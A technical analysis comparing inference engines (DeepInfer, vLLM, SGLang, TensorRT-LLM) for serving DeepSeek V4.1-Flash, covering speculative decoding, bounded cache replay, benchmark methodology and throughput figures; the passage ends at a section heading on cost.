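TensorRT-LLM offers other kinds of speculative decoding. Nvidia's tutorial *Speculative Decoding* covers an ordinary small draft model and EAGLE-3, a drafter that writes one token at a time. Liu and colleagues note that the library can also copy a continuation from earlier text when the answer repeats a long enough passage. None of this shows that TensorRT-LLM can run DSpark. Nvidia submitted eight of the 20 commands for V4.1-Flash, six with vLLM, two with SGLang and none with TensorRT-LLM. It also distributes a four-bit version of V4-Pro that includes DeepSeek's DSpark drafter, but that alone doesn't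 establish that TensorRT-LLM supports it.

An engine without DSpark would be at a disadvantage with V4.1-Flash, because its operator would have to train another drafter or run the model without one. DeepSeek dropped the drafter built into its earlier models, and vLLM's recipe lists DSpark as the only speculative method for these weights.

Acceptance rates complicate comparisons between engines. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Speculative Decoding* warns that engines implement acceptance rates differently, so a gap between two curves may have little to do with speculative decoding. Some benchmarks fix the rate artificially. One AMD set-up in vLLM's recipe assumes 3.51 tokens per step, which means a is about 0.78 if the figure includes the main model's token.

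### The two halves of V4.1-Flash

In most language models, each layer computes a token's keys and values from the output of the layer below. So to fill the KV cache, the engine has to run every prompt token through every layer, even though it needs the final output only for the last prompt token.

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the last 20 the decoder, though the decode stage of serving runs both. The decoder's first layer uses matrix multiplications to compute long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, and the other 19 decoder layers share them. The long-range cache for a prompt is therefore complete almost as soon as the prompt has passed through the encoder. DeepSeek based this design on an earlier one, YOCO.

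The short-range cache is the remaining difficulty. Every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens, using keys and values computed from its own input. To write the first output token, the second half of the layers needs these keys and values for the end of the prompt. They depend on more than 128 tokens, because each token in the window has already attended to the 127 before it in the layer below, and the same is true in each layer below that. DeepSeek gives the exact requirement as 20 × 128 = 2,560 prompt tokens.

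### SWA Bounded Replay

DeepSeek's shortcut is to send only the last 128 prompt tokens through the second half. It calls this SWA Bounded Replay, where SWA stands for sliding-window attention, the short-range kind. One token passing through one layer makes one token-layer, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens then needs:

| Method | First half | Second half | Total token-layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
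| Every token through all 40 layers | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Last 2,560 tokens through the second half | 2,000,000 | 51,200 | 2,051,200 |
| Last 128 tokens through the second half | 2,000,000 | 2,560 | 2,002,560 |

Riley reports DeepSeek's claim that the technique nearly halves prefill computation, which matches the total saving. But for a prompt this long, almost 98% of that saving comes from the model's design, and the rest comes from the approximation, which uses 128 tokens in place of 2,560.

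The approximation matters much more for short messages in long conversations, which are typical of agents. Suppose a tool returns 200 tokens and the earlier text is already in the cache. The first half needs 4,000 token-layers for the new tokens. The second half would need another 51,200 for an exact result, but only 2,560 with bounded replay. Bounded replay therefore cuts the total from at least 55,200 to 6,560.

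Prefill time does not fall in proportion to the number of token-layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* reports tests with batches of eight prompts of 8,000 tokens each, in which the shortcut raised prefill throughput by 56% on eight H200s and by 37% on four GB300s. SGLang runs 21 layers on the whole prompt and the other 19 on the end of it, so throughput would have risen by about 88% if time were proportional to token-layers. Work that does not shrink with the number of layers, such as fixed overheads, probably accounts for part of the difference.

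### Whether the shortcut changes the answers

According to the technical report, the reconstructed short-range cache is "not mathematically equivalent" to the result of a full pass. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the replay starts at token 99,873. In the second half's windows, that token can attend only to itself instead of to 128 tokens, the next can attend to two, and only the last token has a full window. All the replayed tokens can still use the long-range cache, which covers the whole prompt.

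DeepSeek describes the effect on quality as negligible, but its account of the method doesn't compare scores with and without it. The company simulated the replay in the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it. It argues that little is lost because, in practice, information travels a much shorter distance through stacked windows than it could in theory. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026), a paper on short-range attention in another kind of model, also describes the method as an approximate reconstruction.

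The only published scores come from LMSYS. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, V4.1-Flash answered correctly in 453 of 480 attempts both with and without the shortcut. This result is reassuring, but the test is weak because a loss of one or two percentage points could easily go unnoticed in 480 attempts. AIME problems are also usually a paragraph long, so the 128 tokens cover much of the prompt and the shortcut leaves little out. Long documents or agents' histories would test the shortcut better.

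DeepSeek's service uses the same shortcut in the first half when it recomputes 128 tokens of a conversation whose short-range cache is gone. The new tokens after them get slightly different keys and values depending on where the stored text ended, and the service stores these in its long-range cache. Errors from the second half cannot spread this way, because DeepSeek uses its replayed cache only for the current answer. DeepSeek reports barely any loss of quality here too.

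### Replay in the other engines

vLLM has the shortcut for the second half. Its recipe notes that it is now on by default for AMD chips too, although versions from before 13 October crash when a prompt matches stored text. Nvidia's commands for its Vera Rubin GPUs use it for prefill and turn it off on machines that do only decode, which have no prompts to process.

SGLang has both versions and uses the second-half version by default on many chips. In this mode, it cannot report the model's probabilities for prompt tokens, because most of those tokens never reach the last layer. Users have to turn this mode off to measure the probability a model assigns to a given text. The first-half version does not work with speculative decoding, so operators have to choose between simpler cache storage and faster answers.

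| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative decoding | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DSpark | yes | yes | yes | no evidence found |
| Checking only likely drafts | yes | optional, not on AMD | yes, after a separate measurement | no evidence found |
| Replay in the second half | yes | yes | yes | no evidence found |
| Replay in the first half | in DeepSeek's own service | not in the recipe | optional, without speculative decoding | no evidence found |

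### Gains from the model and gains from the engine

V4.1-Flash's design reduces the computation needed for long-range attention, so any engine that runs the model correctly gets this saving. For each new token, a layer reads at most 512 entries from the long-range cache, however long the text is. Only eight of the 40 layers search for the most relevant entries, and most of the others reuse the latest search's results. In the second half of the layers, the first search covers the whole context and also picks up to 16,384 candidates, and the four later searches cover only those candidates.

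Other savings need changes to both the model and the software. Between layers, V4.1-Flash carries four parallel versions of each token's 5,120-number intermediate vector and mixes them at every stage. DeepSeek's original code for V4 moved the equivalent of 20 such vectors to and from memory at each stage. Fusing the operations into one GPU program reduces this to 14 without changing the model. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also changed the model so that each stage uses mixing weights computed one stage earlier. The program then reads the data only once, which reduces the traffic to 10 vectors.

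DeepSeek publishes this program in its DeepGEMM library, which is separate from DeepInfer. SGLang's developers wrote their own version of the optimization, which computes the next mixing weights while attention or the experts are still running.

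## Is DeepInfer faster than vLLM and SGLang on DeepSeek's model?

DeepInfer is probably not faster than vLLM or SGLang on DeepSeek's model, at least on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. When SGLang's developers ran both engines on the same machines, SGLang was slightly faster in prefill and decode. vLLM's developers say that their engine matches DeepInfer in decode, but they make no such claim for prefill. Both teams compared their own engine with DeepInfer less than a week after it became public, and no independent comparison has turned up.

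| | SGLang's developers | vLLM's developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 24 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Prefill | up to 1.04 times DeepInfer's throughput, on four B300 or GB300 GPUs | no claim of equal speed |
| Decode | up to 7.4% better than DeepInfer, on 64 GB300 GPUs | equal to DeepInfer at batch sizes from 8 to 256, with 32 chips per expert group against DeepInfer's 64 |

These gaps are small compared with the effect of testers' choices, such as which prompts to use and which GPUs to count. Nobody seems to have compared the engines on Huawei's Ascend 950.

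### DeepSeek's own benchmarks

DeepSeek published benchmarks with the code, all run on Nvidia chips. Press reports don't quote any prefill or decode throughput from them. Riley reports gains from trimming drafts and from replaying only the end of the prompt, but each gain is relative to DeepInfer without that technique. vLLM and SGLang have both techniques, so these gains are not evidence that DeepInfer is faster.

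DeepSeek's figure of 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster does not measure engine speed either, because many of those tokens probably come from the cache. If 90% of them do, the cluster handles ten times as many tokens as its GPUs compute. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the figure without the cache store and load balancer, which DeepSeek has not released.

DeepInfer has no server, which limits what a fair comparison can cover. *DeepInfer* contrasts its offline batches with vLLM's API server, which also has to receive requests and stream the answers. For example, with 256 requests on each of 64 chips and 20-millisecond steps, a server has to send about 820,000 updates per second. A test of the engines alone leaves out this work, and a slow server could easily cancel a lead of a few percent.

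### SGLang's rerun

SGLang's developers used four chips for prefill and 64 for decode, both within the ranges that 雷峰网 gives for DeepSeek's own set-up.

A 4% lead in prefill speed is hard to notice. If SGLang processes a long prompt in 0.94 seconds, an engine that is 4% slower takes 0.98 seconds. The lead matters more to an operator with thousands of GPUs, who could do the same prefill work with about 4% fewer.

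Accounts differ on whether the 7.4% in decode refers to throughput or to the length of a step. The two are not the same. If a step takes time T and produces N tokens, throughput is N/T. A step that is 7.4% shorter takes 0.926T, so throughput becomes

N / 0.926T = 1.080 × N/T,

which is 8.0% more. If instead throughput is 7.4% higher, the step is only 6.9% shorter. For a step of 20 milliseconds, the two readings give 18.5 and 18.6 milliseconds, so the choice hardly affects the comparison.

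The conversion assumes that both engines produce the same number of tokens per step, which may not be true with speculative decoding. If DeepInfer averaged 3.7 tokens per step and SGLang 3.5, SGLang's shorter step would give it only about 2% more throughput. At 3.4 tokens per step, SGLang would be slightly slower than DeepInfer. Comparing decoding speed therefore requires both the step time and the number of tokens per step.

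Both results are also "up to" figures, so they describe the best case. The smallest DeepInfer deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 128 GPUs. If SGLang reached the best case in both stages, it could do the same work with about 121. The average saving would be smaller.

### vLLM's claim about decode

vLLM's developers compared expert groups of different sizes, 32 chips for vLLM and 64 for DeepInfer. This should put vLLM at a slight disadvantage in reading the experts' weights. Each of its chips holds 12 experts per layer instead of six, or about 9 GB of expert weights instead of 4.5 GB. At 8 terabytes per second, reading them takes 1.1 milliseconds instead of 0.6.

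The extra half millisecond of reading matters most when steps are short. If batch size means requests per chip, as is usual with data parallelism, a batch of eight involves little other work. If such a step takes 10 milliseconds, the extra reading is 5% of it. A batch of 256 might need 30 milliseconds, and the extra reading would then be less than 2%. The claim of equal speed is therefore more impressive for small batches, because vLLM would have to make up the half millisecond elsewhere.

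The smaller group reduces network traffic only slightly. If the router picks experts at random, each token requires sending about 5.4 copies to other GPUs in a group of 32 and 5.7 in a group of 64. The practical advantages are that a slow or failed GPU holds up 31 others instead of 63, and an operator can start with half as many GPUs for decode.

Because the group sizes differ, the test compares two deployments rather than two engines under equal conditions. That may be more useful to an operator deciding what to install. A developer who wants to know which engine has faster kernels would need a test that runs both on 32 chips or both on 64.

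The lack of a claim about vLLM's prefill speed is a larger gap. An agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and then write a short command, so two engines with equal decode speed may not finish its work equally fast. SGLang's small lead in prefill does not show how fast vLLM is, since vLLM has its own kernels and scheduler.

### Published numbers and runs on the same machines

A developer trying to beat DeepInfer can compare new measurements with DeepSeek's published numbers or run both engines on the same machines. The published numbers come from the people who know DeepInfer best, so a beginner's mistake is unlikely to have slowed it down. However, the hardware, software version or counting method may differ from those used in the new measurements.

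How GPUs are counted can change a result far more than the engine does. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), a post by a company that uses its own AI system to optimize code, gives an example from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark site. When prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, the site divides the output by the number of decode GPUs only, which makes the results 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as dividing by all the GPUs. If each stage uses four GPUs and the total output is 40,000 tokens per second, throughput is 10,000 tokens per second per GPU by the site's method and 5,000 when all eight GPUs are counted. Comparing figures from both methods could therefore make one of two identical engines look twice as fast as the other.

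GPUs with the same name may run at different speeds. Artificial Analysis lists a configuration for V4.1-Flash on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, with a power limit of 1,600 watts on the prefill machine and 2,300 watts, the default, on the decode machine. The configuration uses a development branch of vLLM with Nvidia's own patches, and drafts six tokens at a time, while DeepInfer drafts five. Listing the result only as "vLLM on Vera Rubin" would omit these details.

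SGLang's rerun on shared machines removes the differences in hardware and counting, but its tuning is a weak point because developers know the best settings for their own engine and have to learn the other one's. These settings can be detailed. For example, SGLang's guide to running V4.1-Flash, *DeepSeek V4 1*, lists a particular container image for each configuration, and the option names depend on the image. SGLang's developers had little time to learn such details about DeepInfer, which had been public for four days when their results appeared. One badly chosen setting could explain a lead of 4% or 7.4%.

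A test of another model shows how much settings can matter. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports on vLLM and SGLang running Kimi-K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on one server with eight B300s. GPUStack, a program for managing model servers, started both engines. With ten simultaneous requests, the total times were:

| Length of each prompt | vLLM | SGLang | Faster engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
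| 64,000 tokens | 100.5 s | 150.8 s | vLLM, by a factor of 1.5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 295.2 s | 225.3 s | SGLang, by a factor of 1.3 |

The order reversed mainly because the testers had SGLang divide each request's KV cache among the eight GPUs during decode, but left this setting off in vLLM. Reading the cache takes longer as the text grows, so vLLM's steady decode throughput fell by more than two thirds between the two lengths, while SGLang's fell by a fifth. The two engines were about equally fast in prefill. The testers also let vLLM use so much of the GPUs' memory that they ran out during the test, and vLLM had to retry some work. The testers warn against treating the result as a ranking.

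Running both engines on the same server wasn't enough to make this test fair. It would be safest for each team to choose the settings for its own engine, with DeepSeek's engineers choosing DeepInfer's, and for a third party to run both on the same machines.

### Random prompts

Another dispute about the engine tests concerns their inputs. Testers often fill prompts with random tokens, which lets them set the exact length and repeat the test without using anyone's private data. For prefill without a cache, the content of the prompt makes little difference to the amount of arithmetic or to how long each matrix multiplication takes.

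Random prompts can make speculative decoding nearly useless, because the draft model has learned to predict sensible text. In the Kimi-K3 test, random prompts made the acceptance rate of DSpark's drafts extremely low, so 中华网 warns against applying the results to production traffic. If the acceptance rate for five-token drafts falls from 80% to 20%, output drops from 3.7 tokens per step to 1.25. Throughput then falls by two thirds, assuming the steps take equally long.

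Low acceptance may also change how the engines rank. When drafts are poor, an engine that trims them would check only a few, while one that always checks all five would waste time on every step. DeepInfer trims drafts, but SGLang does so only if the operator has profiled the checking step beforehand. A random test could therefore exaggerate the value of trimming or hide the value of good drafts. The 4% to 7% that DeepSeek attributes to trimming is about as large as SGLang's whole lead in decode, so how a test handles trimming could change which engine comes out faster.

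Testers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of accepted tokens artificially. Both engines then produce the same number of tokens per step, so their relative speed depends only on how long each step takes. This method compares kernels and schedulers cleanly, but it does not measure how well either engine decides which drafts to check.

Random prompts also share no opening text, so the engine finds nothing in its cache. But *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of recorded coding-agent sessions, reports a cache hit rate above 95%. At 95%, an engine has to prefill only 5,000 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt. The wait for the first token then depends less on prefill speed and more on how quickly the engine finds and loads the other 95,000 from its cache.

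Testing with random prompts, which leave nothing to reuse, is in one respect fairer to DeepInfer, because it measures the part of the system that DeepSeek released. In a test with heavy reuse, vLLM and SGLang could use the cache stores available for them, but DeepInfer would have to run without DeepSeek's and would look slower than it is in the company's data centres.

### Idealized expert routing

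In a test with idealized routing, the tester replaces the router's choices with artificial ones that give every expert the same number of tokens, so no chip has to wait for another with busier experts.

Real routing would be less balanced than this even if every expert were equally popular. In a decode step with 64 chips, 32 requests per chip and one token per request, the 2,048 tokens need 12,288 expert computations in each layer, an average of 192 per chip. If the choices are random, the busiest chip typically does about 224, or 17% more than average. With 256 requests per chip, the random differences average out more, and the busiest chip does about 6% more than average. The step slows by less than these percentages because reading the weights takes equally long on every chip.

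Systematically popular experts cause longer delays than chance imbalances do, especially in larger groups. If one expert receives three times the average number of tokens, its chip has 17% more work than the others in a group of 32, but 33% more in a group of 64. Idealized routing removes the delays from both chance and popular experts, so it helps DeepInfer's groups of 64 more than vLLM's groups of 32. Two engines that were equally fast under idealized routing might therefore not be on real traffic. Both engines can make extra copies of busy experts to balance the load, which could shrink the difference, but a test with idealized routing doesn't measure how well they do this.

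There are still good reasons to use idealized routing. DeepSeek trains its router to spread tokens evenly across experts on ordinary text, so random prompts sent through the real router may create an imbalance that no customer would cause. An artificial router gives both engines the same load in every run, so a difference of a few percent is more likely to come from the software.

Such a test can show which engine's kernels, scheduler and communication are faster under favourable conditions. To find out which engine serves customers faster, testers need real prompts, the real router and ordinary speculative decoding. A company whose users mostly ask for code will also see different experts used most often, and better drafts from speculative decoding, than one with a general chatbot. It would therefore learn more from replaying a sample of its own requests than from either of the October results.

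### Other hardware and later tests

An issue on SGLang's public issue tracker compares the two engines on eight H20s, an older Nvidia GPU made for the Chinese market. Its results would be a poor guide to speed on Blackwell. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) notes that the H20 has no circuits for multiplying four-bit numbers. To run V4-Pro on this chip, SGLang's developers used special kernels that keep the experts' weights in four bits but compute with eight-bit activations (the model's intermediate results). DeepInfer does not officially support the H20, so a poor result there could simply mean that DeepSeek never optimized for it.

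The most detailed test of V4.1-Flash since October did not include DeepInfer. On 11 November, doubleAI compared vLLM and SGLang with an engine that its AI system Maxwell had optimized for four B200s. The test used AgentX, which sends requests to a running server and includes the pauses while an agent's tools run. Someone would have had to write a server for DeepInfer before it could be tested this way.

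doubleAI reports three times vLLM's peak throughput on the same type of GPU, and answers about twice as fast for each agent when more than a hundred are active. It estimates that its engine comes within about 10% of the hardware's limit when running 64 to 256 simultaneous sessions. These are a company's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, the published vLLM set-ups on B200s left far more speed unused than the few percent that separate DeepInfer from its rivals in the October figures.

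The post also notes that published AgentX results are tuned for one load at a time. The configuration that is fastest for eight agents may be slow for 128, so a curve made from the best result at each load does not show how any single server would perform. Similarly, equal speed from vLLM at batch sizes from 8 to 256 would be more useful to operators if one configuration achieved it throughout than if the developers changed the settings for each size.

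### No result for TensorRT-LLM

There appear to be no published measurements of TensorRT-LLM on V4.1-Flash, against DeepInfer or any other engine. The nearest results are for V4 Pro, an older and larger model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* draws on tests of that model with TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang, the latest from 29 September 2026.

Those V4-Pro results can't replace the missing figure for V4.1-Flash, which sends most prompt tokens through only half of its layers and uses lookup tables. An engine may be fast on V4-Pro without having efficient code for either feature. Nvidia's configuration for V4.1-Flash on Vera Rubin combines Dynamo with vLLM, so it doesn't supply the figure either.

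## What do independent benchmarks say about the established engines?

In independent benchmarks, whether vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM leads depends on the model, the number of simultaneous users and the month of the test. No independent test of all three on V4.1-Flash has turned up, so the closest evidence is for the older V4-Pro. None of these benchmarks seems to include DeepInfer.

### InferenceX and AgentX

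SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, started its benchmark site InferenceX in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) says the benchmark runs continuously, with new results published every day. The original tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. One of them, 8k/1k, has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

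In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Quilici and colleagues collected the sessions at their own firm. The published set has 393 sessions, and the median request contains 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*.

A program between the agent and the model's provider recorded the time and length of each request and a code for every block of 64 input tokens, but not the text. If two requests in a session begin with the same 2,000 codes, they share their first 128,000 tokens. During the replay, the test software fills each block with invented tokens, always using the same tokens for the same code, so the engine can reuse its cache as it could with the real text. Because the text is invented, AgentX fixes the number of accepted draft tokens at a value measured on real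 coding questions.

Each replay begins between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a session. The software loads the conversation so far into the engine's cache, sends ten warm-up requests per agent and then measures for one hour. Each simulated agent waits for its answer, pauses as long as the original agent did and sends the next request. A faster engine gets further through the sessions in the hour, so two engines don't process exactly the same requests. This difference matters most when few agents are running.

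AgentX doesn't check whether the answers are right, so an engine could score well on speed while giving wrong answers. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that affected partly cached prompts when prefill and decode ran on separate GPUs. In a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found the hidden fact in only 2 of 128 attempts because parts of the KV cache were in the wrong places. After the repair, it succeeded in all 128. InferenceX validates accuracy for every published data point, but a check with short questions would probably miss a fault like this one.

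### Who chooses the settings

SemiAnalysis runs the tests on more than 1,000 chips, mostly with the public recipes and standard releases of vLLM and SGLang. Developers from both projects, AMD's engineers and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM team contributed to AgentX. The measurements are independent, but many of the settings come from people with an interest in the result.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that TensorRT-LLM could not run V4-Pro correctly at first because one of its kernels could handle only intermediate vectors of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro's have 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message but not the limitation, so the engine ran but produced invalid text, which a benchmark that measured only speed could have missed. SemiAnalysis eventually wrote the fix itself.

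Developers also change their engines to do well on AgentX. Quilici and colleagues count more than 50 such changes, many of which should also help real users. For example, vLLM's developers limited long prompts to 512 tokens per step so short requests no longer waited behind them. With V4-Pro on B300 GPUs, this raised throughput by up to 93% and more than doubled the speed each user received, though long prompts took longer. The limit is optional, and operators who keep vLLM's default settings would not get this gain.

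### Reading a throughput curve

InferenceX tests each configuration at several loads and plots each result on a chart, with interactivity on the horizontal axis and throughput per GPU on the vertical axis. An engine's curve connects the points that none of its other configurations beats on both measures.

The curves of two engines can cross. Suppose that a decode step takes engine A 12 milliseconds plus 0.04 for each request in the batch, and engine B 8 milliseconds plus 0.06 for each request:

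| Tokens per second for each user | Engine A: tokens per second in total | Engine B: tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 16,000 (533 requests) | 12,700 (422 requests) |
| 50 | 10,000 (200 requests) | 10,000 (200 requests) |
| 80 | 1,000 (about 12 requests) | 6,000 (75 requests) |

At 80 tokens per second per user, engine B has six times engine A's throughput, although its steps are never more than a third shorter. Engine A is close to its limit at that speed, because even an almost empty batch takes 12 milliseconds per step, which limits each user to 83 tokens per second. Very large ratios in benchmark reports can come from comparing engines at a speed where one engine's throughput is close to zero.

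The chart leaves out the wait for the first token. Quilici and colleagues report a change that made SGLang do some decoding between prefills. With V4-Pro in AgentX, output throughput rose by 141%, but the median wait went from 36.5 to 59 seconds. SemiAnalysis is therefore experimenting with a combined measure that divides the length of the answer by the total time:

tokens / (wait + tokens × time per token)

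At 60 tokens per second, a 444-token answer takes 7.4 seconds once it has started. If the wait before it starts is included, the average speed is 47 tokens per second for a 2-second wait and 16 for a 20-second wait.

Throughput in AgentX also includes tokens that the engine reads from its cache. vLLM's developers report 83,000 tokens per second per GPU for V4-Pro on 12 GB300s with 256 agents running. If every request were like the median one and 96% of the input were cached, about 79,000 of those tokens would come from the cache, and the GPU would prefill about 3,300 and generate about 260. The true output is probably higher, because a few long answers raise the average, but most of the 83,000 tokens still come from the cache. This figure is therefore not comparable with one from the 8k/1k test, where the engine has to process the whole prompt.

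### The three engines on the same models

For V4.1-Flash, SemiAnalysis ranks GPUs, not engines. A second benchmark, Artificial Analysis' AA-AgentPerf, also covers the model. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes coding sessions with their real text, which average about 27,000 input tokens per request, far fewer than in AgentX. Artificial Analysis gives participants 500 sample sessions for tuning and keeps the test set private.

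The V4.1-Flash entries in AA-AgentPerf differ in more than the engine, however. On the GB300, Nvidia submitted a vLLM configuration that uses two GPUs, NVFP4 weights and a reduced clock speed. Its SGLang configuration uses four GPUs, MXFP4 weights and low-latency settings, according to the commands Artificial Analysis published. Any of these choices could explain a difference in speed.

Tests of other models come closer to a comparison of engines:

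| Model and chip | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro on B200, June 2026 | fixed lengths | TensorRT-LLM ahead under heavy load, behind at high interactivity |
| V4-Pro on B200, before 21 August 2026 | AgentX | SGLang ahead of vLLM in total response time |
| MiniMax-M3 on Nvidia GPUs, August 2026 | AgentX | vLLM and TensorRT-LLM similar in throughput, vLLM better on the wait for the first token |
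| Qwen3.5 on Nvidia GPUs, August 2026 | AgentX | SGLang's wait for the first token much shorter than TensorRT-LLM's |

The June result is from Shan and colleagues, and the August results are from Quilici and colleagues. SGLang's lead over vLLM is inferred from comparisons with AMD's MI355X. SGLang on the B200 beat the MI355X, which at that time matched vLLM on the B200 in performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that the ranking changed within a week, when improvements to vLLM took it past the AMD chip on 21 August. It is unclear whether vLLM also caught up with SGLang.

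Quilici and colleagues think Nvidia tunes its entries too much for interactivity at the expense of time to first token, especially with TensorRT-LLM, which may explain that engine's long waits. TensorRT-LLM still runs one of Nvidia's two most competitive V4-Pro configurations, on the GB300, so it isn't weak in general. The other configuration runs vLLM on the GB200, and because the hardware differs, the two results don't show which engine is faster.

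SemiAnalysis reports a peak of 97,619 tokens per second per GPU for V4-Pro on the B300 in AgentX. Its *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives a peak of 59,288 on the B200 in the 8k/1k test. Each figure is the best from any configuration of the three engines, so neither shows which engine is fastest. The two workloads also differ too much for the figures to show how much faster the B300 is.

### A test in which the order depends on load

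In its June test of V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis gave the engines prompts and answers of fixed length and raised the number of simultaneous requests. TensorRT-LLM led when batches were large but fell behind when batches were small and each user received tokens quickly. A company that summarizes documents overnight would therefore have preferred TensorRT-LLM, while one with a live coding assistant would have preferred another engine.

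The test has several weaknesses. Shan and colleagues deliberately don't show vLLM and SGLang on the same chart for the same chip, to avoid another public quarrel between the two camps, so readers can't fully rank the three engines. The test also took place only six weeks after V4-Pro's release, when all the engines were still changing quickly and TensorRT-LLM had only recently begun to run the model correctly.

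Speculative decoding could also explain the crossing, since an engine with a less developed version would fall behind with small batches even if its kernels were just as fast. The fixed-length prompts also don't test cache reuse. Prompt length can reverse the engines' ranking too, as it did between vLLM and SGLang in GPUStack's test of Kimi-K3.

### How quickly the results age

SGLang's throughput with V4-Pro on GB300 GPUs rose from about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU in April 2026 to about 11,200 in June. PyTorch reports both figures from InferenceX's 8k/1k test, at roughly 50 tokens per second per user.

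The fivefold increase overstates how much the engine itself improved, because only the June figure includes speculative decoding. Throughput rose 2.1-fold at 40 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding in either month, and 2.6-fold at 80 tokens per second per user with it in both. April throughput also dropped steeply above 40 tokens per second per user, so a comparison at 50 is unfavorable to the old version.

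Even a doubling within two months is much larger than the gap of a few percent between SGLang and DeepInfer in October. Some of the gain came from new kernels that use four-bit numbers for the experts' inputs as well as their weights. More accurate memory accounting let the decode machines run larger batches, and the developers found better ratios of prefill to decode machines. In one run, a one-line fix for an error in the rounding scale raised the share of drafted tokens that were accepted from 57% to 70%.

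Upgrading an engine can raise throughput considerably without any change of settings. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports that throughput rose from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU when the testers replaced version 0.5.5 with 0.5.6, using the same GPUs and four simultaneous requests. The new version came out on 3 December 2025, but InferenceX did not measure its full effect until 31 December. For those four weeks, the site's results at that load showed little more than half the throughput available from the current version.

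### MLPerf Endpoints

MLPerf Endpoints is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its first demonstration version is dated 19 March 2026 and has entries from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). Hardware makers and cloud companies can add results at any time (MLCommons, 2026). The results page charts throughput, interactivity and the wait for the first token at different numbers of simultaneous requests (MLCommons, *MLPerf Endpoints*).

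Version 1.0, from November 2026, uses coding sessions and office workflows, and its models include V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. NVIDIA (2026) gives 9 November as the publication date. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) says 23 November, but Nvidia had already written about the results on the 16th, so the later date may belong to an additional batch. Nexithon quotes these two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72:

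| | 5 simultaneous requests | 1,536 simultaneous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per second in total | 804 | 48,929 |
| Output tokens per second for each user | 161 | 32 |
| Wait for the first token (90th percentile) | 0.2 s | 9.2 s |

With 1,536 requests, the system produces 61 times as many tokens as it does under the light load, but each user gets them at a fifth of the speed. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 3 seconds under the light load and 16 under the heavy one. The throughput of 48,929 tokens per second and the wait of 0.2 seconds come from different loads, so no customer would get both at once. Nexithon says only that the two results come from the same class of system, so the number of GPUs may differ.

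Even the speed for each user depends on how the tester calculates it. In Nvidia's results for Kimi-K3, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs produce 41,414 tokens per second for 1,024 simultaneous requests. Dividing that total by the number of requests gives 40 tokens per second for each user, but Nvidia reports an average of 50.4. A likely reason is that Nvidia averages the speeds of individual requests, while the division gives more weight to slow requests, which stay in the system longer.

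Nvidia compares this result with one in which 48 GB300s handle only 48 requests, because both exceed 50 tokens per second per user. On that basis, Vera Rubin has about 11 times the throughput per kilowatt and 28 times the throughput per GPU. In AgentX, vLLM (2026) found only 7.8 times the throughput per GPU at equal interactivity, even compared with the older GB200. The Vera Rubin results in MLPerf are also provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

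MLPerf Endpoints is less useful for choosing an engine because each company submits a complete system with software it chose. A better result can therefore come from the chips, the engine or the layer that distributes requests.

### Why DeepInfer is missing

All three benchmarks send their requests to a running server. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* includes a command anyone can use to test their own chips, but the command requires the address of a server that accepts the Chat Completions format. MLCommons similarly says of Endpoints, "If it has an API, we can measure it." Somebody would therefore have to write a server for DeepInfer before entering it in any of the three.

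DeepInfer lacks DeepSeek's cache store, but this might hurt it less in AgentX than in a public service. At 890 bytes per token, the long-range cache for the median request takes about 126 MB. A GPU with 100 GB free could hold caches of this size for almost 800 conversations, if the engine keeps them in memory while the agents' tools run.

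## What does serving cost with DeepInfer and with the others?

Nobody seems to have compared the cost of running DeepInfer with that of another engine. On the same chips at the same rent, cost per token depends mainly on throughput. Serving V4.1-Flash therefore probably costs about the same with DeepInfer, vLLM and SGLang, as long as they reuse cached text equally well. DeepSeek's much-quoted $38 per GPU per hour is revenue, which depends on the company's prices and traffic as well as the engine.

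### What DeepSeek disclosed

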